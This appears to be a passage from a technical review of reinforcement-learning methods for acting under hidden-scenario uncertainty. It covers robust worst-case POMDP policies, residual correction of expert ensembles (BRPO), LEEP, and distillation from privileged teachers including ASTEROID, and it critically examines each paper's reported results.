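Galesloot and colleagues give a direct example of a worst-case policy that adapts. An agent has to cross a small grid with an obstacle in one of three places. It can't see its own position, only whether there is an obstacle in its current row, and wind sometimes pushes it south. A policy trained for one layout hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the others. The robust policy uses only two memory states to identify the layout, and its chance of hitting the obstacle is at most about 2% in any of the three.

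Like EPOpt, their training method concentrates on the hard cases, but it finds them with a formal verification tool rather than by sampling. The tool computes exactly which scenario is worst for the current policy. The method then takes ten gradient steps in that scenario, adjusting both how the policy acts and what it stores in memory, and runs the tool again. An update can improve the policy in one scenario and make it worse in another, so the method keeps the best policy found so far and returns it when time runs out. Because many scenarios share most of their structure, the tool can search more than 100,000 of them without checking each one separately.

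Galesloot and colleagues also made a comparison that the 2018 experiments lacked, keeping the memory the same and changing only how scenarios are chosen. They trained a second version that picked a scenario at random each round, as domain randomization does. On a problem with 140 scenarios, it came close to the worst-case version. On one with about 131,000, it did far worse, and its results swung widely during training. A random draw from that many scenarios will hardly ever pick one of the few that determine the worst case. Both versions were judged on their worst-case return, which favours the version trained to maximize it.

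Galesloot and colleagues compared several ways of training on ten layouts from a larger obstacle problem, which has about 12,000. The best policy for the average over the ten had a worst-case return of −173, and worst-case training raised this to −149. Across all the layouts, the two policies had worst-case returns of −230 and −220 respectively. Training on the full set from the start gave −206. Changing the objective gave a moderate gain here, since both policies already had memory.

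The worst-case method didn't always do best. On the problem with 140 scenarios, training for the average over a sample of ten scenarios did slightly better, even when judged by the worst case. On a problem with 1,600 scenarios, worst-case training on ten of them did better than worst-case training on all 1,600. Each method had one hour, and a larger set leaves less time to improve the policy.

Bovy and colleagues compute worst-case policies by planning rather than by gradient training. One of their tests is RockSample, in which a rover on a grid decides which rocks to sample and can check them from a distance with a noisy sensor. Which rocks are good depends on the scenario. In each scenario, the robust policy earned nearly as much as the best policy for that scenario. It also earned far more than a policy built for one scenario but used in another, which is the mistake an ensemble makes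 when it follows the wrong expert.

Computing time rose steeply with the number of scenarios. On a three-by-three grid with one good rock, planning for the worst case took 2.1 times as long as solving all the scenarios separately when there were two rocks, 17.7 times with three, and 65.1 times with four. Planning also took much longer when the rocks were far from the start.

In 2026, Brice and colleagues published a faster exact method for problems with a fixed number of steps. It works backward from the last step, listing the returns each plan would get in every scenario and discarding any plan that another matches or beats in all of them. On a robot navigation problem with a horizon of two steps, the method took 0.02 seconds, compared with 304 seconds for Bovy and colleagues' program. It also solved a five-step RockSample problem with 574 states and 35 scenarios in about 13 minutes, while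 the older program exceeded its one-hour limit. But the longest horizon in any problem it solved was seven steps, which is less than a second for a car that plans ten times a second.

The 2025 and 2026 results show that a robust policy can identify its scenario and act accordingly in small problems with lists of states and actions. They leave open how often large neural networks with memory learn to do this when trained on a worst-case objective, which is what most robotics teams would want to know.

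### What several peaks add

It is tempting to blame the network's output instead. BPO and EPOpt both describe a continuous action, such as a steering angle, by a bell curve, which has one peak. A *mixture policy* combines several:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_{k}w_k(x)\,\mathcal{N}\big(a;\mu_k(x),\sigma_k^2(x)\big)$$

Here x is the policy's input, each μ_k is the centre of one peak, and the weights w_k sum to 1. A *diffusion policy* can also represent several peaks. It starts from random numbers and repeatedly applies a network that removes a little noise, until an action is left. Different random starts can end at different peaks, and the designer doesn't have to choose the number of peaks in advance.

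Unlike the single bell curve, both avoid steering toward the middle of the wall, which raises the average return from −100 to −45. But the result is still equivalent to posterior sampling. If x contains no information about where the gap is, the correct weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and a larger network or more data will only bring the learned weights closer to those values.

The weights can only select the right peak if they depend on the belief or on a memory of past observations. Once x contains the belief, the policy doesn't need several peaks to get a high average return. The Bellman equation in the first section takes a maximum over actions, so for every belief some single action is at least as good as any random mixture. BPO's policy for LightDark had one peak at every step, and it still went to the light first and then to whichever place the belief indicated.

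Policies with separate peaks can help under the worst-case objective. In an example from Brice and colleagues, an agent faces two possible scenarios and has four actions. The first two are each perfect in one scenario, with a reward of 1, and choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. The other two are never the best choice in either scenario, so an expert who knew the scenario would recommend neither. Yet choosing between those two with equal probability guarantees 0.75, more than any single action does. Similarly, when a vehicle faces a wall and can only steer, choosing full left or full right with equal probability raises the guaranteed expected return from −100 to −45. A policy shaped like a single bell curve can't reproduce this choice without also putting some probability on steering into the middle of the wall.

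Brice and colleagues prove that with n scenarios, randomising over at most n fixed plans is enough. The agent draws one plan at the start and follows it to the end, just as posterior sampling keeps one sampled scenario for the whole episode.

A designer who has trained a multimodal policy can test whether the weights on its peaks depend on the scenario. The designer starts the vehicle at the wall, lets it see that the gap is on the left, and checks the weights. If they are still equal, the vehicle will crash in half the runs, even though the policy had the information to avoid it.

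## Correcting the combined advice by further training

A network that BPO trains from scratch has to learn both how to act in each scenario and how to act while the scenario is unknown. The designer may already have planners that act well when the scenario is known. *Residual* training keeps those planners and trains a network only to correct their combined recommendation. Earlier researchers had trained such corrections for hand-designed controllers. Lee and colleagues applied the idea to ensembles of clairvoyant experts in Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization (BRPO).

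### How BRPO trains the correction

1. Build the ensemble and freeze it.
2. Draw a scenario from the initial belief and start an episode.
3. At each time step, query the ensemble for a recommended action a_e.
4. Feed the state, the belief and the recommendation into the residual network, which outputs a correction a_r.
5. Carry out the sum, a_e + a_r, observe the new state and update the belief.
6. After a batch of episodes, update the network by policy gradient, which makes corrections that led to high returns more probable. Then go back to step 2.

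The experts keep running after training because the agent needs a recommendation at every step. Lee and colleagues considered starting instead from a planner that searches over beliefs, which would give much better recommendations but would be too slow to query while the agent is moving.

At the wall, when the belief is 50:50, the averaged recommendation is to drive straight on. The network has to learn to correct this so that the agent looks instead. Once the agent has looked, all the belief's weight is on one expert, whose recommendation is already right, so the correction can be zero.

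This makes looking much easier to discover. Suppose a network without experts has learned to take the detour, which returns 2. If it looks and then takes the detour anyway, it gets 1, so training discourages looking. If it drives through the correct gap with probability q after looking and takes the detour otherwise, it gets 1 + 8q. Looking is therefore worthwhile only if the network already drives through the correct gap more than one time in eight after looking. With the ensemble in place, looking returns 9 from the first attempt.

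Lee and colleagues make the same point about their branching path, where a sensing action at the start reveals which endpoint holds the reward. With 16 endpoints, an agent that chooses actions at random uses the sensing action and reaches the reward in about 1 run in 48. The experts already provide a route to every endpoint, so BRPO only has to learn when to sense.

### Why the ensemble has to stay fixed

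For the residual network, the ensemble is part of the world. If the network outputs a_r, the next state depends on a_r plus whatever the ensemble recommends:

$$T_r(s'\mid s,a_r)=\sum_{a_e}\pi_e(a_e\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_e+a_r)$$

Here T gives the probabilities of the next state in the original problem, π_e is the ensemble, and s includes the belief. The equation defines a *residual problem* with the same states and rewards as the original but with shifted actions. If someone retrained the experts halfway through and the recommendation at the wall moved from 0 to −0.5, a correction of +1 would no longer steer fully right. The residual problem would then have changed during training, and the usual proofs about policy-gradient training would not apply.

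Lee and colleagues prove that, if the ensemble is fixed, a residual policy has the same expected return in the residual problem as the combined policy has in the original problem. They assume that rewards depend only on states, so it is enough to show that each sequence of states has the same probability in both problems.

The proof is by induction on the length of the sequence. Both problems start from the same distribution of states. Suppose the probabilities agree for all sequences up to some length, and take one that ends in s. In the residual problem, the probability that s′ comes next is

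$$\sum_{a_r}\pi_r(a_r\mid s)\sum_a\pi_e(a-a_r\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_a\Big[\sum_{a_r}\pi_r(a_r\mid s)\,\pi_e(a-a_r\mid s)\Big]T(s'\mid s,a)$$

The bracket sums the probabilities of all the ways a correction and a recommendation can add up to a, so it is the probability that the combined policy takes action a. The right-hand side is therefore the probability of s′ in the original problem. The probabilities of longer sequences also match across the two problems, as do the returns, so any improvement in the residual problem is an equal improvement in the original one.

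The written proof has a small gap. It lets the correction depend only on the state, whereas BRPO's network also receives the recommendation. The gap doesn't matter if the ensemble always gives the same recommendation in the same state and belief. But if the ensemble recommends −1 or +1 at random, only a network that receives the recommendation can add the opposite number and always steer at 0. Some of Lee and colleagues' ensembles did act partly at random. The same argument still holds if the recommendation is counted as part of the state.

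### What the guarantee covers

The theorem transfers improvement from one problem to the other, but the improvement itself has to come from the training method. BRPO uses PPO, a policy-gradient method whose idealised form maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\hat{A}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi_\theta)\right]$$

The *advantage* Â estimates how much better an action was than the old policy's average in that state. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. If the advantages are exact and the penalty β is large enough, no update lowers the return.

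In practice, BRPO uses PPO's clipped objective, which replaces the penalty with a rule that ignores any further gain once an action's probability has changed by more than a set proportion. BRPO also estimates the advantages from a limited number of runs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers the objective without clipping. They report that the clipped version still improved on the initial policy in their tests, but this does not guarantee improvement on other tasks.

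The initial policy differs slightly from the ensemble because an untrained network adds random noise to every recommendation. This noise can make the first policies perform worse than the ensemble, as it did in the shelf task and the smaller maze.

The theorem guarantees only a *locally* optimal policy, although Lee and colleagues omit "locally" from the conference paper's list of contributions. In the noisy camera example from the third section, adding a single look before the detour lowers the return from 2 to 1, even though looking until one side leads by three would return about 5.2. Gradient training can therefore converge to the detour.

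### Six simulated tasks

Lee and colleagues compared BRPO with its own ensemble and with BPO and UP-MLE, which both use the Bayes filter but no experts. Several of the competing methods needed help for the comparison to be worthwhile.

| Task | What is hidden | Ensemble's recommendation | Help for the competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | Six people's destinations | One planner using average destinations | None |
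| Cart and pole | Mass and length | Weighted average of nine controllers | None |
| Shelf | Object's position | Planner for the best estimate | Ensemble senses at random |
| Maze, 4 goals | The active goal | Weighted average of the experts | Ensemble senses at random; BPO and UP-MLE get a bonus of size 1 |
| Maze, 10 goals | The active goal | Weighted average of the experts | Ensemble senses at random; BPO and UP-MLE get a bonus of size 100 |
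| Doors | Which doors are open | Weighted average of the experts | Ensemble senses at random; BPO and UP-MLE get a bonus of size 1 |

Sensing matters most where mistakes are heavily penalized or readings are poor. In the smaller maze, the right goal gives 500 points and a wrong one takes away 500 and ends the episode. In the larger maze, a wrong goal takes away only 50 and the agent can carry on. On the 0.35 m wide shelf, a position reading without the sensor has a standard deviation of 5 m, but with the sensor on, it falls to the distance between the hand and the object.

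BRPO improved on the ensemble in all six tasks and beat BPO and UP-MLE in five. In the cart-and-pole task, all three learned to perform optimally, but BPO and UP-MLE needed much more training. Neither BPO nor UP-MLE had access to the experts, so these results show that the experts' advice is valuable, but not that adding a correction is the best way to use it. A network that first learned to imitate the ensemble and then continued with ordinary training would have been a useful comparison.

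In the larger maze, the ensemble that sensed at random averaged 409.5 points. After some tuning, Lee and colleagues found that limiting sensing to the first 150 of the 750 time steps raised its average to 416.3, with a success rate of 96.3%. BRPO averaged 465.7 and always succeeded.

Better timing of the sensor explains only about 7 of the 56 points between the random ensemble and BRPO, at least with this simple schedule. Lee and colleagues attribute the rest to the experts, whose plans don't account for the penalty for passing through a wrong goal. Here, residual training mostly corrected an error that the experts would have made even with full knowledge of the scenario, which is useful but different from learning to act under uncertainty.

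Lee and colleagues also removed the belief from the network's input, so the network had to rely on the recommendation. This made little difference in the mazes but slowed learning on the doors task. The recommendation often reveals the belief. At the wall, for example, an averaged command of −0.8 occurs only when the belief gives a probability of 0.9 that the gap is on the left. With 16 patterns of doors, many different beliefs produce the same average, which probably explains why the full belief helped there.

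### Where BRPO learned to sense

In the mazes, the trained agent sensed mostly around its starting position, where routes divide, and in places with several possible goals nearby. In the doors task, where the sensor works best at close range, the agent drove quickly up to the wall, sensed once or twice, and then went through the closest open door, hardly ever crashing.

Lee and colleagues trained BRPO on the strengthened ensemble, the one with random sensing, so the agent did not have to discover the sensor unaided. Early in training, it already had plenty of readings and experts that could act on them. It learned where sensing was worth the penalty.

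BPO and UP-MLE could not learn the two mazes or the doors without a bonus for gathering information. The bonus adds the expected change in the belief to the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,b,a)=r(s,b,a)+\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\sum_\phi|b(\phi)-b'(\phi)|\Big]$$

With it, both methods began to sense but made no further progress. This fits the earlier calculation at the wall, where sensing helps only an agent that can use what it observes.

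In principle, the Bayes-optimal policy needs no such bonus, and BRPO learned all three tasks without one. When Lee and colleagues added one, BRPO explored too much if the bonus was too large. On the doors task with ε = 100, the agent crashed into doors more often because a crash shows for certain that a door is closed.

The formula explains this behaviour. If each door is equally likely to be open or closed, each of the 16 patterns has probability 1/16. Learning whether one door is open rules out eight patterns and doubles the probability of the other eight, for a total change of 1. The bonus is then 100 points, ten times the penalty for a crash. At ε = 10, the bonus would exactly cancel the penalty.

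A bonus can be harmful even without crashes. If looking at the wall has a penalty of 12 and the vehicle has only one attempt, looking and then driving through returns 4 points less than the detour. The look changes the belief by 1, so any ε above 4 makes the vehicle look when it shouldn't. A designer who needs a bonus to get training started should reduce it to zero before training ends and judge the policy by the original reward.

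### Trials with small cars

Lee and colleagues also tested BRPO on real robots, using model cars about 50 cm long. One car had to get past three others, which stood in for pedestrians with hidden destinations. Twelve cameras tracked every car's position. The researchers trained the policy in simulation and put it on the car without further training.

| | BRPO | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Successful real trials | 29 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
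| Time per successful real trial | 12.4 s | 18.3 s |
| Success rate in simulation | 97.2% | 24.0% |
| Time per successful simulated trial | 6.3 s | 10.5 s |

Each policy had only thirty trials, but the difference is far too large to be luck, and the simulation showed a difference in the same direction. The BRPO car often set off slowly, then sped up once it had passed the first of the other cars, by which time their destinations were usually clearer. Sometimes it waited for another car to pass or drove around it.

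However, the "ensemble" in this experiment was a single planner that assumed the pedestrians would stand still. It drove at a fixed 0.4 m/s and could only steer. Lee and colleagues chose it to represent the limited computing power on a physical robot. Because the pedestrians always move, this planner is not clairvoyant in any scenario, and it would make the same mistake even if the belief were certain. It therefore breaks Lee and colleagues' own guideline that an ensemble must follow the right expert once the belief has settled.

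The 11 successes out of 30 are therefore weak evidence of how well clairvoyant experts would do in combination. A planner that predicted where each car was going and could also brake might have closed much of the gap without any training. The result does support the claim that residual training can start from a very poor planner, which may be more useful to a designer with no good experts.

The simulated crowd task also has only one expert, a planner that predicts each person will walk toward the average of the possible destinations, weighted by the belief. Suppose someone will be either 2 metres to the left or 2 metres to the right of the car's path, with equal probability. The planner predicts that the person will be in the middle, and may steer around that empty spot into one of the places where the person might be. Unlike the planner in the car trials, this one improves as the belief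 settles on the true destination, because the average moves there too. But it averages the scenarios before planning, whereas an ensemble plans for each scenario and then combines the results.

The shelf task follows one expert at a time, so only four of the seven tasks (the cart and pole, the two mazes and the doors) combine several experts' actions. The claim that ensembles never choose to look rests only on the argument in the third section. These experiments don't test it, because Lee and colleagues assumed it when they added random sensing to the ensembles.

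### Uncertainty that comes from too little training data

BRPO needs a list of scenarios and a Bayes filter. Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, consider an agent that has neither. It trains on a limited number of game levels and then has to play new ones. The agent can see everything on the screen, so the problem doesn't appear to involve a hidden scenario.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that doing well on new levels is a problem of acting under model uncertainty. Many different sets of rules or layouts fit the levels the agent has played, and these call for different behaviour in new levels. They describe the test as an *epistemic POMDP*, in which each episode draws one environment from those that fit the training data, and the agent isn't told which. If the initial probabilities are right, an agent's expected return in this problem equals its expected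 return at test time.

Their example is an agent that sees a picture and has to keep guessing its label until it is right. Suppose that, given the training data, only two labels are possible, with probabilities 0.64 and 0.36. An agent that always guesses the likelier label never finishes in 36% of episodes. An agent with memory tries the likelier label first and, if that is wrong, the other, which takes 1.36 guesses on average.

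An agent without memory should guess at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should guess each label with probability proportional to the square root of the probability that the label is right. Here that means choosing the likelier label 57% of the time, which takes 1.96 guesses on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce an agent that gives a fixed answer for each picture, because that is the best policy when the right label for every picture is known, as it is during training.

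Many training methods reward a policy for keeping its actions varied, but adding randomness everywhere is not a general solution because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be. For example, an agent should walk straight to the exit in a maze like those from training, but may do better by exploring at random in an unfamiliar one.

### How LEEP ties the experts together

Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), represents the uncertainty with several versions of the training set, one for each member of an ensemble. It makes each version by drawing levels at random from the training set, with replacement, until the version has as many levels as the original. With 200 levels, each member trains on about 127 different ones, some of them more than once. Where the data don't determine the best action, the members tend to learn different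 actions.

BRPO corrects its experts from outside and never changes them. LEEP trains the experts themselves, using a lower bound on the return J of the combined policy π:

$$J(\pi)\ge\frac1n\sum_i J_i(\pi_i)-C\sum_i\mathbb{E}_s\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))}$$

Here π_i is the i-th of n members, J_i(π_i) is its return in its own version of the environment, and C is a constant that depends on n, the largest reward and the discount factor. If the members disagree, high individual returns do not guarantee a high return for the combined policy. In the wall example, each expert returns 10 in its own scenario, but following one at random returns −45 on average.

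Each member therefore trains on its own levels with ordinary PPO, plus a penalty for differing from the combined policy:

$$L(\pi_i)=L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\pi_i)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

L_RL is PPO's usual loss, which falls as the return rises. In the wall example without the options to look or wait, suppose one member trains with the gap on the left and the other with the gap on the right. If each drives through its own gap, each gets 10, but the combined policy splits evenly between left and right, so each incurs a penalty of α ln 2. If both take the detour, each gets 2 with no penalty, which is better for both when α is above 8 / ln 2, or about 11.5. The penalty can therefore produce a hedging action that no expert would recommend alone.

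For a related objective, Ghosh and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the members that jointly optimize it combine into the best policy for the sampled environments. But the bound behind this result applies to policies without memory. Without memory, LEEP can learn to hedge or vary its actions, but it can't learn to gather information and remember it.

The rule that combines the members takes the highest probability that any member gives to each action, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

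$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_i\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_i\pi_i(a'\mid s)}$$

Suppose three of four members put all their probability on turning left at a junction and the fourth puts all of its probability on turning right. Averaging the probabilities makes the agent turn right a quarter of the time, while LEEP's rule makes it turn right half the time. If the agent returns to the junction after each wrong turn, LEEP's rule takes two attempts on average whichever direction is correct, while averaging takes four if the correct turn is right and 1.33 if it is left. LEEP's rule therefore needs fewer attempts on average if the fourth member is correct more than a quarter of the time.

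### LEEP on new game levels

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, four games from Procgen. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of games that generate their own levels. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes ranging from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25. In Heist, the player has to find the keys to coloured locks to reach a gem. In BigFish, the player eats smaller fish and dies on touching a larger one. Each agent trained on 200 levels and then played new ones. LEEP used four members and α = 1.

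Over five training runs per game, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's test scores fell during training to below those of the untrained policy, while LEEP's did not.

In other tests on Maze, an ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so having several members explains only part of the gain. Replacing the combination rule with a plain average also lowered the score.

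*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) later supported some of these results. It presents a method called ExpGen and compares it with LEEP, using the original LEEP code. On Heist, LEEP's test score is 4.5, compared with 2.4 for PPO. On BigFish, LEEP scores 4.9 and PPO 2.9, a larger advantage than Ghosh and colleagues found. But on Dodgeball, LEEP scores 1.9 and PPO 2.2, so the original gain did not reappear.

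ExpGen scores 7.4 on Heist and beats LEEP on every game. Its developers attribute this lead to better exploration during the test. Methods that train a network to ignore irrelevant visual details do better than ExpGen on several other games, so poor results on new levels can have causes other than a failure to handle uncertainty.

An agent can also use the test episode to work out which member of its ensemble to trust. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) describes APE-V, which learns only from recorded data and keeps several estimates of each action's value. During an episode, it shifts between these estimates according to what happens. After training on recordings from 1,000 Procgen mazes, it solved 79% of new ones, more than either a version that ignored the uncertainty or a cautious version that acted on deliberately low value estimates.

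## Teaching a learner from experts that know the scenario

BRPO has to run its experts at every step, even after training, whereas *distillation* uses them only during training. The designer builds a *privileged teacher*, an expert that sees the hidden scenario, and trains a learner to imitate it from ordinary observations. The trained learner then acts without experts or a Bayes filter.

The simplest version is *behaviour cloning*, in which the learner trains on recordings of the expert. In another common version, DAgger, the learner acts, and the expert gives the action it would take in each state the learner reaches. The training data then also covers situations that arise only from the learner's mistakes. But in both versions, an expert that knows where the gap is never recommends looking for it.

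### What the best imitator does

Let h be the learner's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, and let b_h(φ) be the probability of scenario φ given that history. Write π_φ for the expert's action probabilities in scenario φ. Their average is

$$\bar\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_{\phi}b_h(\phi)\,\pi_{\phi}(a\mid s)$$

Suppose training penalizes the learner's policy π by its KL divergence from the expert's policy. Each penalty is an average of log(π_φ/π), which equals log(π_φ/π̄) + log(π̄/π). Averaging over the scenarios gives

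$$\sum_{\phi}b_h(\phi)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\phi}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_{\phi}b_h(\phi)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\phi}\,\|\,\bar\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi)$$

The learner can affect only the last term, which is zero when π = π̄. The best imitator therefore reproduces the experts' actions averaged over the scenarios consistent with its history.

At the wall, this means going left half the time, right half the time and never looking, for an average return of −45. If training instead penalizes the squared error of the steering command, the best imitator outputs the mean command and drives straight into the wall. The loss function thus determines which of the earlier fusion rules the learner acquires through training.

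Researchers call the difference between the expert's return and the learner's the *imitation gap*. Early remedies added reinforcement learning so that the learner could discover useful actions that no expert takes. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs et al., 2021) presented ADVISOR, which adjusts the balance between imitation and reinforcement learning during training. *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman et al., 2023) also used reinforcement learning to make the learner explore. Both methods still have to find the useful actions by trial and error, which can take many attempts when rewards are rare.

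### When copying is enough

The gap is small or absent when the learner's observations reveal what the expert knew. In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), a driving agent first learned to drive with access to the exact layout of the scene, and a second agent with only a camera then imitated it. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, attribute the success of this approach to the second agent's ability to recover the layout from its camera images.

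Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied the cases in between, where observations reveal most of the hidden state but not all of it. If rewards are scaled so that the total return lies between 0 and 1, the best imitator's return is below the expert's by at most

$$2\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_{s}b_t(s)\big]$$

Here b_t(s) is the probability of hidden state s at time t, given the learner's history. Each term is the chance that the learner's best guess about the hidden state is wrong. At the wall, that chance is 0.5 when the learner chooses, so the limit is 1. This is the whole range of possible returns, so the limit guarantees nothing.

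Song and colleagues analysed a *perturbed block MDP* to find out when the sum stays small. In this model, each observation identifies the hidden state with probability 1 − δ and may be misleading with probability δ. For example, δ = 0.01 for a sensor that gives the right reading 99% of the time.

If the hidden state changes deterministically, evidence about it accumulates and the chance of a wrong guess shrinks exponentially with time. The total loss is then at most proportional to δ, however long the task is. A learner that receives only the last L observations can lose more, but for δ = 0.01 the upper bound on this extra loss shrinks by a factor of about 3.5 each time L increases by one.

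If the state changes at random, old evidence goes out of date. In the extreme case, every step draws a fresh state, and a longer memory doesn't help. The learner then misreads the state with probability about δ at every step, so its behaviour drifts away from the expert's over a long task. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it looks for the action with the best average return given an unreliable reading, instead of trying to match the expert. That action may be a hedge that the expert would never choose.

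A scenario that stays fixed for the whole episode is closer to the deterministic case, because evidence about it doesn't go out of date. But the model also assumes that every observation is informative, whatever the agent does. This assumption fails when the agent waits at the wall, and Song and colleagues leave tasks that require deliberate information gathering to future work.

They tested the theory on three simulated bodies, a walker, a dog and a humanoid, which had to walk or run using camera images, usually the last three frames. Without added noise, DAgger reached the highest return on all three bodies. It also took less time than reinforcement learning, even including the time to train the expert. Behaviour cloning was competitive on the walker but fell behind on the other two.

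Song and colleagues then added random noise to the motor commands of the dog and the humanoid. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning generally overtook DAgger. More frames sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger. These results fit the theory, although motor noise is only one way a real environment can be random.

When the test noise level was 0.2, learners did better copying some experts trained under stronger noise than copying the expert trained at 0.2. The margin was large for the humanoid and small for the dog. Experts trained under stronger noise tend to act similarly in similar states, so the learner loses less when it confuses those states. The same idea applies in the wall example, where a learner could copy both experts perfectly if the designer trained them to take the detour, and would get a return of 2 instead of −45.

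### Three doors

Suppose a reward is equally likely to be behind any of three doors and stays behind the same door from one episode to the next. The agent opens one door per episode. Behaviour cloning produces a learner that picks a door at random every time, so it succeeds one time in three and needs three tries on average. An agent that remembers which doors have failed is equally likely to need one, two or three tries, for an average of two.

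No expert demonstrates elimination, because every expert opens the right door immediately. Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, nevertheless taught learners to eliminate options by copying such experts. In their method, ASTEROID, the learner produces the history and the expert then shows what to do next:

1. Train a first learner on expert runs with an empty history. This learner guesses.
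2. Draw a scenario. Let the current learner act in it for k episodes without seeing the scenario, starting with k = 1, and save the history, including the rewards.
3. Run the expert in the same scenario.
4. Train the learner to predict the expert's actions from the saved history and what the expert has observed so far in its own run.
5. Increase k by one and return to step 2.

In the first round, the learner might open door A and find nothing. This happens only when the reward is behind B or C, so the expert opens B in half of the matching runs and C in the other half, and the learner copies this split. If the learner instead finds the reward behind A, the expert opens A again in every matching run, and the learner copies that too. In the second round, some histories contain failures at both A and B, and the expert then always opens C.

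The learner still imitates the average given by the formula for π̄, but h now contains failed attempts, which remove scenarios from b_h. A learner that draws one of the remaining scenarios and follows that scenario's expert for an episode is doing posterior sampling, even though it never computes a belief.

The histories have to come from an agent that can't see the scenario. If they came from recordings of the expert, every history would show success on the first try, and the learner would have no examples of what to do after a failure.

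The earlier Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) also pairs histories with expert actions, but typically generates the histories with random actions. It needs data that cover every history the agent might encounter, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If the doors are far away, a randomly moving agent rarely reaches one, so most of its histories contain no useful information. ASTEROID's learner walks to a door from the first round because it has already copied experts that do.

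DAgger has a different problem, which is that its learner can keep changing direction. Suppose there are two doors, one ten steps to the left and the other ten steps to the right. DAgger labels each step of the learner's path separately, with "left" in one scenario and "right" in the other. The best imitator therefore picks a direction at random at every step and needs 100 steps on average to reach either door. ASTEROID trains on whole expert runs, in which a first step to the left always leads to the left door, so the learner keeps going the way it started and arrives in ten steps.

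In tasks with only one episode, the learner acts for a random part of the episode and the expert takes over from the state the learner has reached. In later rounds, the learner acts for longer before the expert takes over. The learner can then learn, for example, where to search next when it has already searched half a table.

### How far errors can accumulate

Poddar and colleagues prove that, under three ideal conditions, the learner matches posterior sampling exactly on every history in its training data. The data must cover the histories the learner produces, the network must be able to represent posterior sampling, and training must find the best possible fit.

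Let ε be the average difference between a learner's choices and those of posterior sampling, measured on the learner's own histories. Over K episodes, the total difference is at most proportional to εK. For a learner trained on a fixed set of histories, the limit grows with εK², because an early mistake leads to a history unlike those in its data, which makes further mistakes more likely. With ε = 0.01 and 40 episodes, the sums in the two proofs are 0.4 and 8.2. Both are upper limits, so they don't prove that training on fixed histories must do worse.

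Poddar and colleagues turn these differences into lost return by assuming that a wrong choice affects only the episode in which the learner makes it. The learner's expected regret is then at most that of posterior sampling plus a term proportional to εK. This assumption suits a mouse that returns to the start of a maze after each attempt, but not a vehicle that a crash would destroy.

### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

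Poddar and colleagues tested ASTEROID in eleven environments, including grids with hidden goals, a four-legged robot searching for a target, object search in simulated homes, Procgen mazes that the agent sees through a 3 × 3 window, and robot arms with limited sensing. They report about twice the return of competing methods for the same amount of exploration. When a robot arm had to find and lift a cube using only touch and its own previous action, ASTEROID succeeded about 92% of the time, compared with about 48% for behaviour cloning.

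On the robot-arm tasks, Poddar and colleagues report needing about 100 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning. For lifting a cube by touch, they list about 24,000 training runs, compared with about 100 million steps for reinforcement learning. If every run lasted as long as the 240-step test episodes, the reduction would be only about 17-fold, so the 100-fold figure seems to depend on runs that ended early. The comparison also leaves out the expert's training, which took about 8 hours of reinforcement learning. Even so, training the expert first was much more efficient than learning directly from limited senses. When the arm had to insert a peg using a wrist camera, direct reinforcement learning reached only about 10% success after roughly four days.

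Two competing methods, reinforcement learning and ADVISOR, did very badly on some longer tasks with rare rewards, though reinforcement learning found competitive search strategies on a 5 × 5 grid.

Poddar and colleagues also compared ASTEROID with Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic that wrote short control programs for the robot. On the peg task with only the wrist camera, ASTEROID succeeded about 78% of the time and Claude about 50%. Claude succeeded about 65% of the time with full information, so hiding information lowered its success rate by about 15 points. ASTEROID's rate was about 12 points below that of its own fully informed expert. Most of the difference between ASTEROID and Claude therefore seems to come from skill at handling the peg, although Poddar and colleagues conclude that models like Claude lack the ability to explore.

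For a test on a real arm, the researchers trained the learner in simulation and switched the cameras off. A cube lay somewhere in a 10 × 2 cm area, and the arm could sense only its joint angles and how far its gripper had closed. If the gripper closed completely, the cube wasn't there. The ASTEROID learner kept trying other places, while the behaviour-cloning learner tended to break down after a failed grasp.

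Poddar and colleagues report a 40% improvement in success rate, over ten trials per method. If this means percentage points, the difference is four successes, which is too few to rule out luck. The recorded movements are better evidence, because they show the arm searching as the method predicts.

### Trying is different from looking

These results are compatible with the earlier argument that experts never explore. Each of the learner's attempts is an action some expert would take, and the learner gains information only because it can observe the result of a failed attempt. For the arm without cameras, closing the gripper is both the expert's normal action and the best way to find the cube, and a miss takes little time.

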